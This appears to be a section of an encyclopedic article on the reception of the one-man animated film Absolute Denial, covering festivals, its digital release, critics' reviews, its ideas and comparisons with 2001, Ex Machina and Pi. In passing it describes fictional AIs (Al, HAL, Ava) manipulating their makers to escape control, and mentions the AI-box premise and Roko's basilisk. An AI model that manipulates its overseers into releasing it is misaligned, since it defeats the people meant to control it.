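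Annecy was the film's most important festival. Cineuropa's *20 feature films set to compete in Annecy* (2021) calls it the biggest gathering in world animation. *Absolute Denial* was one of nine films in Contrechamp, the second of its two feature competitions. In the organisers' announcement, CITIA's *The 2021 Feature Films Official Selection is Revealed!* (2021), the artistic director Marcel Jean credited the whole film to one man and wrote that it "once again" showed an AI getting ahead of its creator. The phrase "once again" suggests that he found Braund's way of making the film fresher than its subject, and several critics later agreed. Cineuropa reported that cinemas could fill only 65 per cent of their seats and that the competition features would not be available online, so the audience can't have been large.

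The film also played in Shanghai in 2021. Its UK premiere followed at the Edinburgh International Film Festival, which, according to Slater-Williams, screened it in person on 22 and 23 August and online from 22 to 25 August. In the autumn it went to Sitges, a Spanish festival of fantasy and horror, and then to the Trieste Science+Fiction Festival, whose programme lists its Italian premiere on 28 October. PIFFF showed it in Paris on the afternoon of 3 December. InScience, a Dutch festival of films about science, also lists it but gives no screening date. At Fantastic Film Festival Australia, which ran from 21 April to 6 May 2022, Cameo Cinemas screened it with a short called *Immaculate Virtual*.

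In its American announcement, the film's distributor, Shout! Studios, lists nominations at Annecy, Sitges and Trieste, but *Absolute Denial* won none of those prizes. Annecy Festival's *2021 Award Winners* lists *Bob Spit*, a Brazilian stop-motion documentary, as the winner of the Contrechamp Award and the Canadian film *Archipelago* as the recipient of a jury distinction. Dash Shaw's *Cryptozoo*, which had also competed against *Absolute Denial* at Annecy, won best animated feature at Sitges, according to Sitges Film Festival's *Palmarès 2021*.

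The film was in two competitions at Trieste. The Asteroide Award, for emerging directors of science fiction, horror or fantasy, went to *Gaia*, from South Africa. The Méliès d'argent, for the best European fantastic feature, went to *Warning*, by Agata Alexander. The Méliès International Festivals Federation's *Trieste Science+Fiction Festival Méliès selection 2021* lists seven features in that competition, so the film's "nomination" meant only that it had been selected to compete. The same is true at Annecy, where all nine Contrechamp films were up for the award. Selection by the festivals' programmers was still an achievement for a film this cheap, but no jury singled it out.

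The juries were open to handmade animation. The Trieste Science+Fiction Festival gave one of its other prizes to *Mad God*, a stop-motion film that Phil Tippett had spent 34 years making. The festival's online viewers gave their audience award to *Junk Head*, a Japanese stop-motion feature that they rated 4.47 out of 5 on average. Braund's film took an extraordinary amount of labour, which was less unusual on this circuit than among features in general.

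### Digital release

Shout! Studios released the film in the US and Canada on 6 December 2022, about 20 months after Imagine. Viewers could rent or buy it on Apple TV, Amazon, Google Play, YouTube, Vudu, Microsoft and other digital platforms. The deal covered only those two countries, though Braund had told Zippy Frames that he would be happy with distribution "in a lot of territories".

AWN's *AI Unleashed*, a report on the trailer, states that the film would also open in cinemas on the same day. This is probably a mistake. AWN credits Shout! as its source and follows the company's announcement closely, but the announcement mentions only digital platforms, and AWN doesn't name a cinema. A few screenings may have taken place, but the only cinema showings with firm evidence were at festivals.

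Schertzer, who reviewed the film for Film Threat six days after it came out, thought it could earn an Oscar nomination for best animated feature and said he would vote for it. The Academy requires a run in American cinemas, so a film released only online could not have qualified.

In October 2026, the review aggregator Rotten Tomatoes still linked to the film on Fandango's streaming service, called Vudu when the film came out. US viewers can therefore probably still watch it there, though such links sometimes stay up after a film is removed. Labocine, a streaming site for films about science, listed it as unavailable in June 2026.

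### The drawing and the one-man production

Nearly all the critics admired the animation, but many also admired the fact that one man had made it. A viewer who didn't know that might have been less generous. In Screen Daily, Allan Hunter praised an "impressive fusion of ideas and artistry" and called the story's weaknesses forgivable in a handcrafted, low-budget film. In Screen Anarchy, Ard Vijn called the film "interesting rather than great" but thought it very cool for something made on a tiny budget. Schertzer wrote that people should revere Braund for writing, directing and animating it all.

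Some reviewers praised the visuals. Schertzer liked their simplicity and thought they never looked crowded or too childish for adults. Bubbleblabber's reviewer noticed that David's design is basic and the sets have little detail, but thought they needed no more. David's all-white body stands out against every background, and the grain over the image makes it look dirty, which suits his self-neglect. RMITV's reviewer saw the rotoscoped movement as the only sign of humanity in a deliberately bleak film. This is roughly what Braund intended, as he had chosen rotoscoping to keep the drama grounded.

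The main visual complaint came from Ashley, who thought Braund overdid the kaleidoscopic images of David's confusion in the late scenes and lost the momentum he had built.

### Al's voice and David's character

RMITV's reviewer thought Al stole the film and called Jeremy J. Smith-Sebasto's performance wonderful. Hunter enjoyed the wit of the early conversations, in which Al asks what music David likes and says his own taste runs from John Denver to Franz Liszt. Bubbleblabber's reviewer thought Al's voice had just enough distortion to sound artificial. Cameo Cinemas advertised the film by quoting a user of the film site Letterboxd, who wrote that Al's voice "has got me acting UP".

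Vijn disagreed, but only about the later scenes, where the computer develops a menacing voice. He called this a big cliché and probably the film's worst fault. He also thought it unnecessary, because HAL had frightened audiences in 1968 just by speaking politely. RMITV's reviewer found the same change the most terrifying thing about Al, because "his rage is human".

Vijn has the better argument if Al is a machine trying to talk its way out, since a menacing voice would put David on his guard. But if Al has become David's inner demons by then, as Braund suggested to Nagaishi, the voice is in David's frightened mind and wouldn't need to stay polite. The film doesn't settle which Al is, so viewers' opinions of the voice may depend on which explanation they prefer.

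Critics also differed over David. Schertzer found him very relatable, as a student in a "quarter-life crisis" who is trying to manage his work and relationships. Vijn, who mistakenly calls him Nick (the actor's first name), thought he was "a bit of an asshole" with a blind spot for every risk, and looked forward to seeing him fail. RMITV's reviewer considered him a standard character who doesn't think about the consequences of his actions. Critics were warmer about Nick Eriksen's acting, which Bubbleblabber's reviewer called impeccable.

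### The second half

The most common criticism is that the film weakens after Al turns against David. Hunter thought the story left itself with nowhere to go and lost a little momentum. Vijn complained that things get weird without a proper explanation. Ashley called the late twist ingenious, but thought it nearly bogged the film down. RMITV's reviewer found it somewhat sudden, though still enjoyable.

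The Wee Review published the harshest of these reviews. Its critic thought the 71-minute film stretched an idea for a short too thin, with almost entire minutes in which very little happens, and found the conclusion unsatisfying. The slow passages may be there because still images saved Braund drawing.

Bubbleblabber's reviewer loved the same part of the film, enjoyed not knowing when David's psychosis had taken over, and thought the climax was worth the wait and tied the whole story into "a neat little bundle". PIFFF's programme note also praises the film for never going round in circles, but it counts for less than a review because festival programmers write such notes to sell tickets.

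Braund says the disorientation shows what severe anxiety feels like. That is a fair reply to Vijn, because a man losing his grip on reality wouldn't get a proper explanation either. It doesn't do much to answer The Wee Review's complaint, since confusing scenes can still be too long.

### The ideas

Critics took different messages from the film. Schertzer read it as a warning to programmers and scientists not to play God. Ashley thought it was about people's fear that their own creations will make them redundant. The Imagine festival's programme note, which FilmBooster reprints, calls it "a meditation on the maker, not the machine". This reading is closest to Braund's stated aim of moving away from technology. The Wee Review's critic saw the same shift as a loss, saying that the film starts to explore whether people could control an AI but gets distracted by upending everything.

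Eye for Film gave the film two stars and objected to its premises, citing Roko's basilisk and Pascal's wager. Roko's basilisk is the idea, from a 2010 post on the web forum LessWrong, that a future superintelligence might punish people who knew it could exist but didn't help to create it. Pascal's wager is the seventeenth-century argument that believing in God is rational because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. In both, an enormous reward or punishment makes up for a tiny probability. Both are also open to the reply that someone can just as easily imagine a god or a machine that punishes the opposite choice.

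This objection hardly applies to the film's story. David builds Al because he thinks he can improve on the human brain, and none of the critics suggests that he fears punishment if he doesn't. When Al offers him enormous rewards, David turns them down. The nearest thing to a wager is Armstrong's simulation argument, but the film seems to leave out its threats of torture. The AI-box premise also assumes much less than the basilisk does, since it requires only that a clever machine could talk one tired man into making a mistake.

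### Comparisons with other films

Critics compared *Absolute Denial* most often with *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Stanley Kubrick's 1968 film. Schertzer thought Braund had obviously taken inspiration from it, and Zippy Frames described the story as coming directly from it, with a twist. Al has the same calm voice as HAL, and Imagine's programme note compares the climax to the "Stargate" sequence, in which Kubrick's astronaut hurtles through a tunnel of coloured light. Unlike HAL, who already runs the spaceship and can kill the crew by himself, Al can do nothing unless he persuades David.

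*Ex Machina*, Alex Garland's 2014 film, is a closer match. A young programmer comes to a remote house to test Ava, a humanoid robot, who tries to win his sympathy so that he will help her escape. Fantastic Film Festival Australia mentions both films in its programme, but The Wee Review's critic thought Braund's film was nearer to *Ex Machina*, though far less good. Garland could use an actor's face and body to make the manipulation convincing, while Braund had to do it with a voice and some text on a monitor, which is closer to Yudkowsky's game but harder to keep interesting for 71 minutes.

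The link with *Pi* comes mainly from Braund, who named it as an influence. Aronofsky's film is also in black and white, and its hero, Max Cohen, is an obsessive, solitary mathematician who fills his flat with a home-made computer and becomes increasingly paranoid. Hunter gives David's surname as Cohen, and Bubbleblabber's reviewer mentions a Max among the voices on David's phone, so the names look like a deliberate tribute.

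Several writers also mention *Frankenstein*, including Hunter, Ashley and the Australian festival's programmers. The comparison fits the beginning, when a lone inventor gives life to something he can't control. It fits less well later, because David can't stop talking to his creation, whereas Frankenstein runs away from his.

### How far the film reached

*Absolute Denial* has had very few reviews, most of them from festival coverage or specialist sites. Rotten Tomatoes lists only three, by Schertzer (7 out of 10), Vijn (6 out of 10) and Hunter (no score), and gives no overall percentage. Three of the others, in The Skinny, The Wee Review and Kneel Before Blog, came from coverage of the Edinburgh festival, where Ashley took part in a scheme for young critics. Schertzer's review was one of the few that coincided with the American release. With so few reviews, one enthusiastic or hostile critic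 makes a big difference to the overall impression.

There is also little record of what ordinary viewers thought. The film had fewer than 50 audience ratings on Rotten Tomatoes in October 2026, almost four years after its release. One user, writing in November 2024, called it "bonkers". The good ratings at Imagine came from people who chose to attend a festival of fantastic films, so they are weak evidence of how a wider audience would react. Among the reviewers, Paura explored the film's connection with AI safety in the most depth, in an essay that discusses Bostrom and the AI-box experiment at length. Most of the others treated Al as the latest in a long line of film computers that turn on their makers.
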